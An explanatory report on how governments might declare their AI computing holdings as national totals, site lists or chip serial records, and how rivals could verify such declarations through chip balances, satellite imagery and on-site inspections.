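# Declaring State AI Compute: National Totals, Site Lists and Chip Serial Records

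## What a compute declaration is and the three levels of detail

A compute declaration is a formal statement in which a government tells other governments, or an international body, how much computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) it holds. Nuclear treaties have relied on similar declarations for decades. Governments report their missiles or nuclear material, and foreign inspectors visit to check. No governments have yet agreed to make such declarations for AI, though several researchers who study possible AI treaties build on the idea.

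Computing hardware suits declarations because outsiders can count it. Chips sit in buildings, draw electricity and come from very few factories, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and don't show up on satellite images. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, TSMC alone makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips.

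A compute declaration covers the chips a state holds, but not what they are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes declarations of compute ownership, which include information about data centers, from workload declarations, in which a state explains how it produced a given model or output. Declaring ownership is less intrusive, because the information is less directly useful to a competitor or an adversary. A government can declare its holdings at three levels of detail: a single national total, a list of sites, or a record of every chip.

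An AI chip is a processor for the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models, usually a data-center GPU (graphics processing unit). Chips vary widely in performance, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Operators connect chips into clusters, so that thousands can work on one task, and house the clusters in data centers, which supply electricity and cooling. Based on figures in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts continuously, and one with 1,000 draws about 1 megawatt.

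A declaration is close to useless unless it states its unit. A government with 30,000 new chips, each three times as powerful as an H100, could truthfully report either 30,000 chips or 90,000 H100-equivalents.

### What counts as state AI compute

State AI compute means the AI chips that a government or its military owns, operates or reserves for its own use. Problems arise when a chip meets only one of these conditions.

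If a defense ministry buys 5,000 chips and runs them in its own building, they clearly belong in its government's declaration. Somebody still has to decide whether chips bought by national laboratories, public universities and state-owned companies also count. Two countries with similar holdings could report very different figures because one does its research through ministries and the other through state-owned firms.

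Rented chips are harder to classify. If a ministry signs a three-year contract for 5,000 particular chips in a cloud company's data center, and no other customer uses them, those chips are reserved and count toward the declaration. Computing time bought by the hour from a shared pool doesn't count, because no particular chips are reserved. The ministry's work may run on one set of 5,000 chips tonight and another set tomorrow, with a bank's work on the same machines in between. The ministry gets much the same computing either way, so a government that wanted to report a lower figure could let its reservations lapse and buy by the hour.

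The rented chips may also be abroad. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that AI developers can rent data-center capacity in another jurisdiction to get around checks that depend on a chip's location or on tracing shipments. A ministry could do the same. Under the definition above, the renting state should declare those chips, and an agreement would need a rule to stop the host state from counting them as well.

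If a defense contractor owns and staffs a cluster but uses it only for the air force, the chips still count as state chips because the air force has reserved them. If the contractor instead sells a third of the cluster's time to commercial customers, the wording of the agreement determines whether the whole cluster counts, two thirds of it or none.

Ownership is the easiest of the three conditions to document because it leaves invoices. Rival governments care about use, but often only the user knows about it. A declaration that counted owned chips and long, exclusive reservations above some size would probably cover most of what matters, but it would miss hourly purchases.

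### One set of holdings at three levels of detail

Country A is an invented country with 1,000,000 AI chips. Companies hold 900,000 of them, and the government holds the other 100,000 at 20 sites of 5,000 chips each. For simplicity, every chip is an H100 and all 20 sites belong outright to a ministry or the armed forces. Each government site then draws about 5 megawatts.

Suppose Country A joins an agreement on state AI compute. It declares 90,000 chips at 18 sites but leaves two sites off the list. The 10,000 chips at those two sites are undeclared compute, AI chips that a declaration should cover but does not. They are a tenth of the government's holdings and a hundredth of all the chips in the country.

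Here is what Country A would hand over at each level, with invented entries.

| Level | Sample entry | Number of entries |
|---|---|---|
| National total | Government AI compute on 1 January: 90,000 H100-equivalents | 1 |
| Site list | Site 7, naval research center, street address and coordinates: 5,000 H100 chips | 18 |
| Serial record | Chip 0417-22-90356, type H100, Site 7 | 90,000 |

A national total consists of one or a few summed figures, with no locations. In a site list, the government names each facility and the compute it holds. A serial record has one entry per chip, with its unique identifier, type and location. Adding up the chips at each address in a serial record gives the site list, and adding up the sites gives the total, but a total cannot be broken down into sites, or a site list into individual chips.

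All three documents contain the same omission. The site list shows eighteen sites with 5,000 chips each, which matches the national total of 90,000, and the serial record has 90,000 lines. Someone who had only these documents would see no reason for suspicion.

Each document also needs a date, because governments buy, move and scrap chips. The first full declaration is called the baseline declaration, and the other parties check later changes against it. A falsehood in the baseline carries over into later declarations. If Country A leaves out two sites at the start and then reports every later purchase honestly, its total will still be 10,000 chips too low years later.

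New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian long-range nuclear forces from February 2011, used all three levels of detail. The public saw national totals. The US State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2020) gives 675 deployed missiles and bombers for the United States and 510 for Russia as of 1 September 2020. The two governments also exchanged data by base and location, and the totals were sums of the base data, as the US government explained to the Senate in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier made up of letters and digits. Either government could publish the totals, but neither could publish coordinates, identifiers or site diagrams unless both agreed. The scale was small compared with a serial record for AI chips. The 2020 totals cover 1,185 deployed missiles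 and bombers in the two countries together, while Country A alone would list 90,000 chips. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, which halted inspections and information exchanges, according to NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires*, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

### Declaring is not verifying

A compute declaration is a government's claim about its own compute, and verification is how another party finds out whether that claim is true. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, define verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. They call the state trying to show its good conduct the Prover and the state examining the evidence the Verifier. Two rivals that exchanged compute declarations would each have to play both roles.

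Governments can monitor each other without declarations, and they can make declarations that nobody checks. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that under some nuclear treaties Washington and Moscow only tracked each other's weapons by satellite, and presumably with spies, while under others they also reported numbers, types and locations. Unchecked reports are familiar from domestic rules that require AI developers to describe their own systems. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says such self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

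An unchecked declaration still has some value, because it commits a government to a statement that others may later prove false. If Country A has declared 18 data centers, a satellite photograph of a nineteenth may show that the declaration was false, whereas without a declaration it would show only that the data center exists.

Which checks are possible depends partly on what the declaring state has consented to, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts the methods on that basis. Foreign governments can watch from satellites, study customs data and follow large payments without anyone's permission. Inspectors need access to the site. Automatic location reports from chips require an agreement on how manufacturers build the chips. Inspectors can't tell from a national total which sites to visit, and this is a large part of the appeal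 of totals to ministries that want to keep secrets.

### Correctness and completeness

Verifying a declaration means checking its correctness and its completeness, and completeness is much harder to check. A declaration is correct if everything in it is as stated, and complete if it omits nothing that belongs in it. Country A's site list is correct but incomplete. An inspector who visited all 18 listed sites would find 5,000 chips at each, as declared, but would see no sign of the two sites the list omits.

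At declared facilities, Baker explains, nuclear inspectors measure the material, verify the layout and keep up surveillance. To find secret facilities, they depend on tips from national intelligence agencies and their own limited information, and then investigate the suspect site. An earlier version of the international system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. In each case the weapons program was discovered, or the government abandoned it, before it produced a weapon. But Iraq came close enough, despite inspections, that policymakers greatly strengthened the system.

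Where a government hides its chips matters as much as how many it hides. Suppose Country A had listed all 20 sites but declared only 4,500 chips at each. The total would again be 90,000, with 10,000 chips missing, but inspectors could expose the lie by visiting one site and counting carefully. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also distinguishes undeclared clusters inside known data centers from undeclared clusters that stand alone. Inspectors already have the addresses of the known data centers. With only a national total, other governments could not tell whether Country A had undercounted the chips at each site or left out whole sites.

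The three levels differ in how much they help in checking a declaration's correctness and completeness. A national total barely helps with correctness because it lists nothing an inspector could examine. It helps somewhat with completeness because outsiders can compare it with their own estimates of the country's compute. A site list helps mainly with correctness, but it also helps with completeness because other governments can compare the listed sites with the data centers they can see.

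Of the three levels of detail, a serial record is the best for checking correctness. It lets an inspector tell whether the chips at Site 7 are the same ones a colleague saw last week at Site 6, which a count alone can't show. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore pairs the two, using unique identifiers to confirm that the right chips are present and a count to confirm that none is missing. A serial record also helps check completeness, but only when someone finds a chip that matches no entry. A chip like this in an army building is evidence of undeclared compute, even if the inspector doesn't know how many others there are.

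Limiting the declaration to state compute makes completeness harder to verify at every level. Companies in Country A hold 900,000 chips that the agreement does not cover. If a foreign analyst spots one of the two missing sites and finds it absent from the list, the government can say that the building belongs to a company. The analyst must then show who owns or uses the chips, which brings back the question of how to count cloud leases and defense contractors. An agreement that covered every large cluster in the country, whoever owned it, would rule out that answer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes a similar approach, with a draft agreement under which countries would gather their AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could confirm that the chips were present and see whether they were running. This would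 demand far more of countries than declaring what the state itself holds.

### Four positions

Supporters of national totals argue that militaries might agree to give one, and that rivals could learn something about scale from even a single figure. Supporters of site lists reply that a declaration is of little use until inspectors have places to visit. Supporters of serial records argue that, because a truck can move thousands of chips overnight, only an entry for each chip prevents a government from showing the same ones twice. Others propose moving in stages. Governments would first publish a total and, at the same time, fix the details with a cryptographic commitment, a short code that ties them to a hidden document so that they cannot alter it before they reveal it.

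## The case for declaring national totals

A government can declare a national total soon and on its own. The declaration requires no treaty or inspectors and doesn't reveal the chips' locations to rivals.

Governments have declared national totals of nuclear material. In *Stockpile declarations*, Fetter cites the military plutonium inventories that the United States and Britain published as examples of unilateral declarations, which a state makes expecting others to reciprocate. He notes that states usually do not use formal inspections when they declare only for transparency.

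The main argument for declaring a total is that without one, rivals may overestimate a state's compute and build up in response. Fetter points out that poor information about another state's forces can lead to unnecessary spending, competition and even conflict. Suppose Country A's government holds 100,000 AI chips, but its rival, Country B, guesses that the number is between 50,000 and 300,000. Cautious planners in Country B prepare for 300,000 and buy chips to match. Country A notices the purchases and starts buying too. A declared total might have prevented this.

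Public estimates for real countries have ranges at least as wide. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of US export controls. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, treat their data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. The newsletter ChinaTalk made its own count in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and argued that Washington should monitor Chinese compute more closely because the resulting range was so wide.

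All of this depends on whether Country B believes the figure. A government that wanted to hide a buildup would also declare a low number, and Country B's planners know it. Fetter thinks transparency suits states that are fairly content with the status quo or want to cooperate in changing it. He adds that a state with much smaller forces than its adversaries may feel safer if nobody knows how small they are. If two governments assume the worst of each other, an unverified total would probably change few of their plans.

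### What a total has to specify

Companies already publish totals of their compute, but outsiders struggle to compare them. Tesla told investors that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents of training compute at the end of September 2025, but Epoch AI notes that it did not explain how it converted its chips into that unit. OpenAI reported its compute as electrical power, with 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 gigawatts a year later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The published figures don't include the conversion needed to rank the two companies. Two governments would have the same trouble comparing their totals if they published them without agreeing on counting rules.

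The rules must first define which chips count. Epoch's estimates cover only dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. *How to Catch a GPU* also sets aside consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, and leaves open whether anyone could use them to break an agreement. If a declaration left out consumer graphics cards, a ministry could buy them to add compute without declaring it.

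Epoch converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. An 8-bit operation represents each number with eight binary digits. Using fewer digits makes the arithmetic faster but less exact. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

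A government could instead report raw speed in FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second), but it would have to state the precision, because a chip's speed usually halves when the number of bits used for each number doubles. An H100 performs roughly 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so the same 100,000 H100s in Country A amount to 99 exaFLOP/s (billion billion operations per second) at 16 bits and 198 exaFLOP/s at 8 bits.

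Total processing performance removes this ambiguity by multiplying the speed by the number of bits, which for an H100 gives the same answer either way. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* argues that the choice between these measures rarely matters, which is right for most modern chips. But a chip that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic counts for half as much in Epoch's H100-equivalents as in total processing performance, because Epoch substitutes its 16-bit speed. A government with a lot of older hardware could therefore choose total processing performance to look stronger or H100-equivalents to look weaker.

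Megawatts are easier to compare with a power bill, but the number of chips they represent depends on the power assumed per chip. An H100 draws up to 700 watts by itself, about 1,000 watts by the rule of thumb in *How to Catch a GPU*, and 1,472 watts when Epoch includes the rest of the server equipment. A declaration of "100 megawatts" could therefore mean about 143,000, 100,000 or 68,000 H100s.

The choice of unit can also change which country has the higher total. Suppose Country A still holds 100,000 H100s, while Country B's government holds 20,000 H100s and 40,000 B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. By Epoch's figures, a B200 provides about as much compute as 2.5 H100s and draws 2,080 watts, including its share of the server equipment's power.

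| Government holding | Chips | H100-equivalents | Power of chips and servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A: 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | 100,000 | 147 megawatts |
| Country B: 20,000 H100s and 40,000 B200s | 60,000 | 120,000 | 113 megawatts |

Country A is ahead in chips and megawatts, but Country B is ahead in computing power because its newer chips do more work per watt. A common ceiling of 130 megawatts would force only Country A to cut, and one of 110,000 H100-equivalents would force only Country B to cut. In a negotiation, Country A would therefore have good reason to argue for a ceiling in H100-equivalents, and Country B for one in megawatts.

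None of these units measures everything a military would care about. Epoch cautions that Huawei's chips may not reach their rated speeds in practice. It has also begun to measure how well chips run finished AI models, taking memory and the links between chips into account. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on that measure, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents are still the best choice for a first declaration because outside analysts already use them, provided that the government also lists how many chips of each type it holds so that anyone can redo the conversion.

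A national total goes out of date quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a total from last winter would be much lower than today's.

Counting stored chips can noticeably raise a total. Epoch estimates that CoreWeave, a US cloud company, had about 781,000 H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, and about 852,000 including chips that were waiting for electricity. A government that declared only its running chips could leave out a warehouse full of them without making a false statement.

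Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits leased chips to the cloud company that owns them. Under that rule, a ministry that rented all its compute would declare zero, even if it had reserved every chip. Governments also sponsor compute they don't own. In 2025, Nvidia earned 15 percent of its data-center revenue from what it calls "sovereign AI", projects that national governments champion but companies mostly own. Outsiders rarely see the contracts that determine whether a government has reserved any of those chips.

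Declarations also need a rule for overseas chips, because a country's share depends on whether analysts count chips by owner or by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 to Chinese companies, including their chips in other countries but excluding smuggled ones. Epoch's newer data set on chip imports counts chips by location, and shows that about 10 percent of the computing power added since 2022 ended up in China.

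### Totals that governments already publish

China's government regularly publishes a national figure for what it calls intelligent computing capacity. Chinese officials sort computing power into general computing, supercomputing and intelligent computing, as CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) explains. Intelligent computing consists of GPUs and similar AI processors. The industry ministry put its capacity at 2,185 EFLOPS (exaFLOP/s) at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026).

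That English report doesn't give the precision, but a Chinese one, Xinhua's *赋能千行百业 开启未来新篇* (2026), specifies 16-bit operations and puts the figure 177 percent higher than a year earlier. At 16 bits, one EFLOPS is the performance of roughly 1,000 H100s, so the ministry's total is about 2.2 million H100-equivalents. Assuming 8-bit operations would halve that estimate to 1.1 million.

Two official bodies have also given different totals for the same day. The Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the head of the National Institute of Data Development put capacity at the end of June 2026 at 2.4 million PFLOPS, or 2,400 EFLOPS. The gap of 215 EFLOPS is equivalent to more than 200,000 H100s, twice the entire government holding of Country A. Different counting rules may well explain the gap, but neither body's announcement explains how it counted.

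The latest figure is 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), which also reports 52 computing centers with more than 10,000 AI chips each.

Chinese officials appear to build these totals from reports by data center operators. The Shanghai Data Bureau's *上海市数据局、上海市通信管理局关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026) invites suppliers of computing power to join a city platform, on condition that they report the type and scale of what they have. A national platform monitors 1,129 facilities and can direct 110,000 PFLOPS of their capacity to the economy, major research projects and government services, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). That is about 7 percent of the national figure for the end of 2025, and it may include ordinary computing as well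 as AI computing. These publications give no closer figure for the compute available to the state, but most of this capacity probably belongs to companies and serves other customers too.

None of these announcements mentions military compute. The totals probably leave out most military chips, because the armed forces are unlikely to register with a city platform that rents capacity to local businesses, but the announcements don't confirm this. The totals also don't separate government-owned compute from company-owned compute. China has therefore shown that a large power will regularly publish a national figure for AI compute without inspectors, but it has not yet shown this for state AI compute.

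### Testing a total by chip balance

Outsiders can check a declared total without entering the country. They estimate how many chips the country has made, imported, exported and retired, then add the first two figures and subtract the other two. Suppose they estimate that Country A's factories have made 300,000 chips, that its companies and ministries have imported 820,000, and that the country has exported 70,000 and scrapped 50,000. That leaves 1,000,000 chips, which they can compare with the total Country A declares.

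For production, analysts mostly work backwards from sales. Nvidia earned 102.3 billion dollars from computing products in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, according to Epoch AI. At an average price of 30,000 dollars that would be 3.4 million chips, and at 40,000 dollars only 2.6 million. Epoch narrows the range by splitting the revenue among chip types with different prices. It also compares the result with the supply of memory, packaging and silicon wafers, a check that Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes. Even so, the top of a typical 90 percent range in its sales data is about twice the bottom. (A 90 percent range has, by the analysts' reckoning, a 90 percent chance of containing the true figure.)

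Import and export figures come from customs records and export licenses. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that the US government holds records of quantities and end users, but that these show cumulative shipments, not which chips are in a building now. An exporting government could use such records to see how many chips a foreign ministry had bought openly, but it would miss chips the ministry bought through a front company. The records would also still list chips the ministry had since sold or thrown away.

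Smugglers leave no customs record, so analysts have to look for discrepancies. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia cataloged servers equivalent to only some 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, though that remains an allegation. This comparison worked well because someone had both purchase records and a count of the hardware. A government that declares only a total does not provide such a count.

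Retired chips matter less for now. Epoch doesn't model them because it judges that most of the world's AI computing power is too new to have worn out. Timing is a bigger problem. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not start running in a data center until weeks or months later. On any given date, a balance will therefore include chips that are not yet running.

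### How accurate a balance can be

Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025 show how much the error varies with what the owner discloses.

| Holding | Median estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Google's own TPU chips | almost 4 million | 3.1 to 4.5 million |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 811,000 to 866,000 |
| Chips smuggled into China | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

CoreWeave is publicly traded and reports its power capacity and, for some years, its number of GPUs, so Epoch can estimate its compute to within about 5 percent. Smugglers don't report anything, so Epoch assumes that journalists and prosecutors have found between 10 and 80 percent of diverted chips, and that guess accounts for most of the uncertainty in its estimate of smuggled chips. Military compute is likely to be closer to smuggled chips than to CoreWeave in how hard it is to estimate.

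Epoch AI's published categories of chip owners don't include governments. Its "China" category groups Chinese customers together and doesn't mean that the Chinese government owns the chips. By Epoch's count, five US companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. *How to Catch a GPU*, published in July 2026, cites Epoch data in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips are traced to the company that owns them. Of the rest, 1.12 million belong to the China category and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Country A's two missing sites, with 10,000 chips between them, would make up 0.3 percent of that last group.

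China's official total can be checked against outside estimates. According to 高 (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, the National Data Administration reported 1.59 million PFLOPS at 16 bits for the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's numbers imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million by legal import or domestic production, and adding smuggled chips gives a total between 1.5 and 2.8 million. The official figure is near the bottom of this range, which is so wide that the figure would still fall inside it if Chinese officials had left out a million H100-equivalents. The comparison is even less precise because Epoch leaves out Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei.

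Suppose outsiders can estimate Country A's national stock to within 15 percent, which is better than Epoch manages for most of its sales figures. They would put the stock between 850,000 and 1,150,000 chips. The error of 150,000 chips either way is larger than the government's holding of 100,000. Even if outsiders knew that companies held exactly 900,000 chips, the government could hold anything from zero to 250,000 and the totals would still balance. Outsiders would not notice that Country A had left out 10,000 chips, or even that it had left out all of the government's chips.

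A balance works much better on a total for the whole country. If Country A declared a total of 600,000 chips, the figure would fall far below the range, and rivals could demand an explanation. A government might therefore publish both the national stock and its own share of it. Outsiders could test the national figure, but they would have to subtract what companies hold to test the government's share. If every company in Country A disclosed as much as CoreWeave does, outsiders might be able to estimate the companies' 900,000 chips to within 5 percent. Their estimate could still be off by 45,000 chips, more than four times the number Country A had left out.

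## The case for declaring sites

A site list is the least detailed declaration that an inspector can check by visiting a site and counting chips. If Country A declares 18 sites of 5,000 chips each, a foreign inspector can choose one and check whether 5,000 chips are there.

Outsiders can also check part of a site list without visiting, because a large AI data center needs a lot of cooling and electricity. Commercial satellites can photograph details less than a meter across. According to Wasil and colleagues, that could be enough to identify specialized cooling units, and infrared images could show the heat from the chips. A government that listed 5,000 chips at a site and installed 50,000 would therefore risk exposure before any inspector arrived. It could reduce the risk by building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water or putting the data center inside a power plant.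 But concealment is harder at a declared site, because rivals know where to look and can watch the construction.

The nuclear record offers some evidence that governments rarely cheat at the sites they list. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a civil facility under comprehensive inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to do so but never carried out their plans. Baker's evidence is that none of his sources mention such a case, so he would have missed a diversion that nobody noticed. Still, Syria, North Korea, Iran and Iraq all had undeclared facilities, as one would expect if listed sites were a bad place to cheat.

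*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* starts its low-tech plan with governments reporting where their AI data centers are and inspectors visiting them, even though it argues for concentrating on chips instead of data centers. It prefers chips because only a small fraction of the world's tens of thousands of data centers are likely to house AI chips, and because developers are getting better at training one model across several data centers, which makes any single site less important. But it considers site reporting and inspections technically feasible immediately, while it puts secure location reporting by the chips themselves at least two years away, so even people who would rather track chips need the addresses first.

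### What a site entry contains

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains the fullest model for a site entry, in a draft agreement that covers company chips as well as state ones. Each government would submit a register with the location, type and quantity of its chips, the network links between them and, where available, their serial numbers. A site list leaves out the serial numbers, but it should add the operator, power capacity and floor plan so that inspectors can compare these with the chip count. The entry for Country A's Site 7 might look like this.

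| Field | Invented entry for Site 7 | How others could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | Position of Building 12 at the naval research center | Satellite images, then a visit |
| Operator | The navy, with a contractor's technicians | Contracts, electricity bills, interviews with staff |
| Chips | 5,000 H100s in 625 servers | A count in the server rooms |
| Power capacity | 6 megawatts | Transformers, cooling equipment and meter readings |
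| Network links | One fast network joins all 625 servers; no fast link to other sites | Cables and switches |
| Floor plan | Two server rooms, one storeroom, nine other rooms | A walk through the building with the plan in hand |

A site's declared coordinates have to identify a single building, since a naval base may have hundreds of buildings. Governments have exchanged this kind of information before. Under START I, the 1991 treaty that cut US and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, the two sides made a classified agreement to exchange coordinates and site diagrams.

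The chip field needs to list chip types as well as numbers. An inspector who counted 5,000 chips at Site 7 and didn't notice that they were B200s would underestimate the site's computing power by a factor of about 2.5. The count also has to include chips that are broken or still in their boxes. Under the draft agreement, governments would treat such chips as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. Without a rule like this, Country A could write off 1,000 working chips as scrap and keep using them somewhere else.

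Power is the easiest field for outsiders to check, but also the easiest to misread. If Site 7 drew 9 megawatts instead of the expected 5, the extra 4 megawatts might power 4,000 undeclared H100s, or ordinary computers or a wind tunnel on the same meter. The draft agreement asks governments to avoid putting AI chips in the same facility as unrelated computers, which would make the meter reading far more useful. But switched-off chips draw no power, and Wasil and colleagues caution that power measurements may reveal only large violations.

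Network links matter because chips need fast connections to train one large model together. Two sites of 5,000 chips with a fast enough cable between them could do some of the work of a single site of 10,000. Inspectors can follow the cables and look at the switches inside a building, but a link to another site is harder to judge because a fiber-optic cable looks much the same whatever it carries. Inspectors would have to see the equipment at both ends.

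A site's floor plan shows inspectors where to expect chips. Baker suggests that governments declare the function of each room, so that inspectors can compare the building with the plan and look for secret rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

This information goes out of date when chips move. Under the draft agreement, governments would submit the first register within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, which would need the approval of the agreement's technical body. Baker also proposes a minimum time that each data center must keep a chip before shipping it on. Without one, an operator who was 400 chips short could always claim that they had left the day before.

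### An inspection at Site 7

Baker describes how inspectors could check declared chips using methods taken mainly from nuclear arms control. He aims to show that reliable checks are possible and makes no recommendation. At Site 7, an inspection like this would start with short notice. The IAEA's older agreements gave governments 24 hours to prepare for an inspection. Governments that have signed its stricter protocol get two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances. Two hours is probably too little time to disconnect several hundred servers and drive them away, but a day might be enough. The draft agreement suggests that inspectors be able to reach every site within 12 hours of landing at an airport with scheduled international flights.

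Once at the building, the inspectors should watch the exits before they count anything. Otherwise, staff could wheel undeclared servers out of the second server room while the inspectors were in the first. Baker would have them check whatever leaves the building or a room they haven't yet inspected. Inspectors did something similar at missile factories under the 1987 treaty that banned US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. They could weigh any vehicle big enough to carry such a missile, and in some cases x-ray it. A server is much smaller than a missile, so the inspectors at Site 7 would have to look into every van and handcart.

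Next they would walk through the building with the floor plan. They could measure the rooms, since a corridor five meters shorter than the plan shows may have a room behind its end wall.

The inspectors then count the servers at Site 7, which has 625 with eight H100s each. If checking a server takes two minutes, the job takes one person about 21 hours, or four people a little over five. The inspectors would also have to open some servers to confirm that they contain eight chips of the declared type.

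Then they would search the rooms where the plan shows no chips. Baker suggests looking through them and using equipment that can detect chips. The storeroom will probably be the hardest to search, because boxed chips give off no heat and make no noise.

Before leaving, the inspectors could install cameras at the exits and in the rooms that are supposed to contain no chips. Baker adds that simple video and audio recorders could pick up the noise of someone building another room later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would also keep cameras on the chips themselves if visits were too infrequent to catch operators moving them. This kind of monitoring is routine at nuclear facilities, where the IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

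A navy may refuse much of this. Under the draft agreement, automated monitoring can replace some of foreign inspectors' physical access to facilities that are sensitive for national security. That exception is reasonable in an agreement that mostly covers company data centers, but it could apply to most of the sites in a declaration of state AI compute. If inspectors at Site 7 could watch the gate but never enter the server rooms, they would confirm that the site existed but learn little about how many chips it held.

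Now suppose that Country A gives full access, and inspectors count 5,000 chips at each of the 18 listed sites. The count confirms the declared 90,000 and rules out a few hundred extra chips hidden in each building. It gives no information about the two unlisted sites, which inspectors would need other methods to find.

Even the 90,000 figure depends on nobody moving the chips during the inspections. If the inspectors took three weeks to visit all the sites, Country A could truck the same servers from site to site ahead of them. Inspecting all 18 sites on the same day would prevent this, but would take 72 inspectors at four per site. A smaller team could instead check a sample of serial numbers, which requires a serial record.

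### How large a site must be to count

A site list needs a minimum size, or governments would have to list every laboratory with a few chips. Proposed minimums vary widely. In 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a domestic reporting rule for computing clusters that can perform more than 10^20 operations per second in AI training and have network links faster than 300 gigabits per second, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). That is about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision or 100,000 at 16-bit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* focuses on uses of thousands of AI chips for several months, so that oversight does not intrude on smaller projects. The draft agreement covers any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents.

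| Proposal | Minimum size in H100-equivalents | Would it cover Country A's 5,000-chip sites? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed US reporting rule | About 50,000 to 100,000 | No |
| Draft agreement, optional first stage | 100,000 | No |
| Draft agreement, optional second stage | 10,000 | No |
| Draft agreement, main text | More than 16 | Yes |

Under the first three thresholds, Country A could hold 100,000 chips and truthfully submit an empty list.

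The draft agreement's limit of 16 chips is meant to stop anyone from training very powerful models in secret. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated 8-bit speed would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, the point at which the draft would require approval for a training run. They would take two years to reach 10^24, where it would ban training altogether. Someone with 16 unlisted chips could therefore pass the first threshold but would find it impractical to reach the second. Few individuals would be affected, since 16 H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. A government could keep two eight-chip H100 servers in a building without listing them, but would have to list a building with three.

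A declaration of state compute is meant to give rivals an accurate idea of how much a government holds, and small sites add little to that. Suppose Country B's government spreads its 120,000 H100-equivalents across one site of 60,000, three of 10,000, twenty of 1,000, eighty of 100 and a hundred of 20.

| Smallest site on the list | Sites listed | H100-equivalents covered | Share of the holding |
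|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 | 60,000 | 50 percent |
| 10,000 | 4 | 90,000 | 75 percent |
| 1,000 | 24 | 110,000 | 92 percent |
| 100 | 104 | 118,000 | 98 percent |
| 17 | 204 | 120,000 | 100 percent |

Lowering the minimum from 1,000 to 17 adds 180 sites but only 8 percent of the compute. The distribution is invented, but real governments probably also have a few large clusters and many small ones. The IAEA monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities worldwide, and at the lower minimum Country B's government alone would have more than a quarter as many sites to inspect.

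The argument for a low threshold is that governments may split up their chips to avoid listing them. If only sites with at least 1,000 chips had to be listed, Country A could keep 10,000 chips off the list by spreading them over 11 buildings. If every site with more than 16 chips had to be listed, hiding the same number would take 625 separate locations, which would be expensive to run and hard to keep secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several groups of about 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers.

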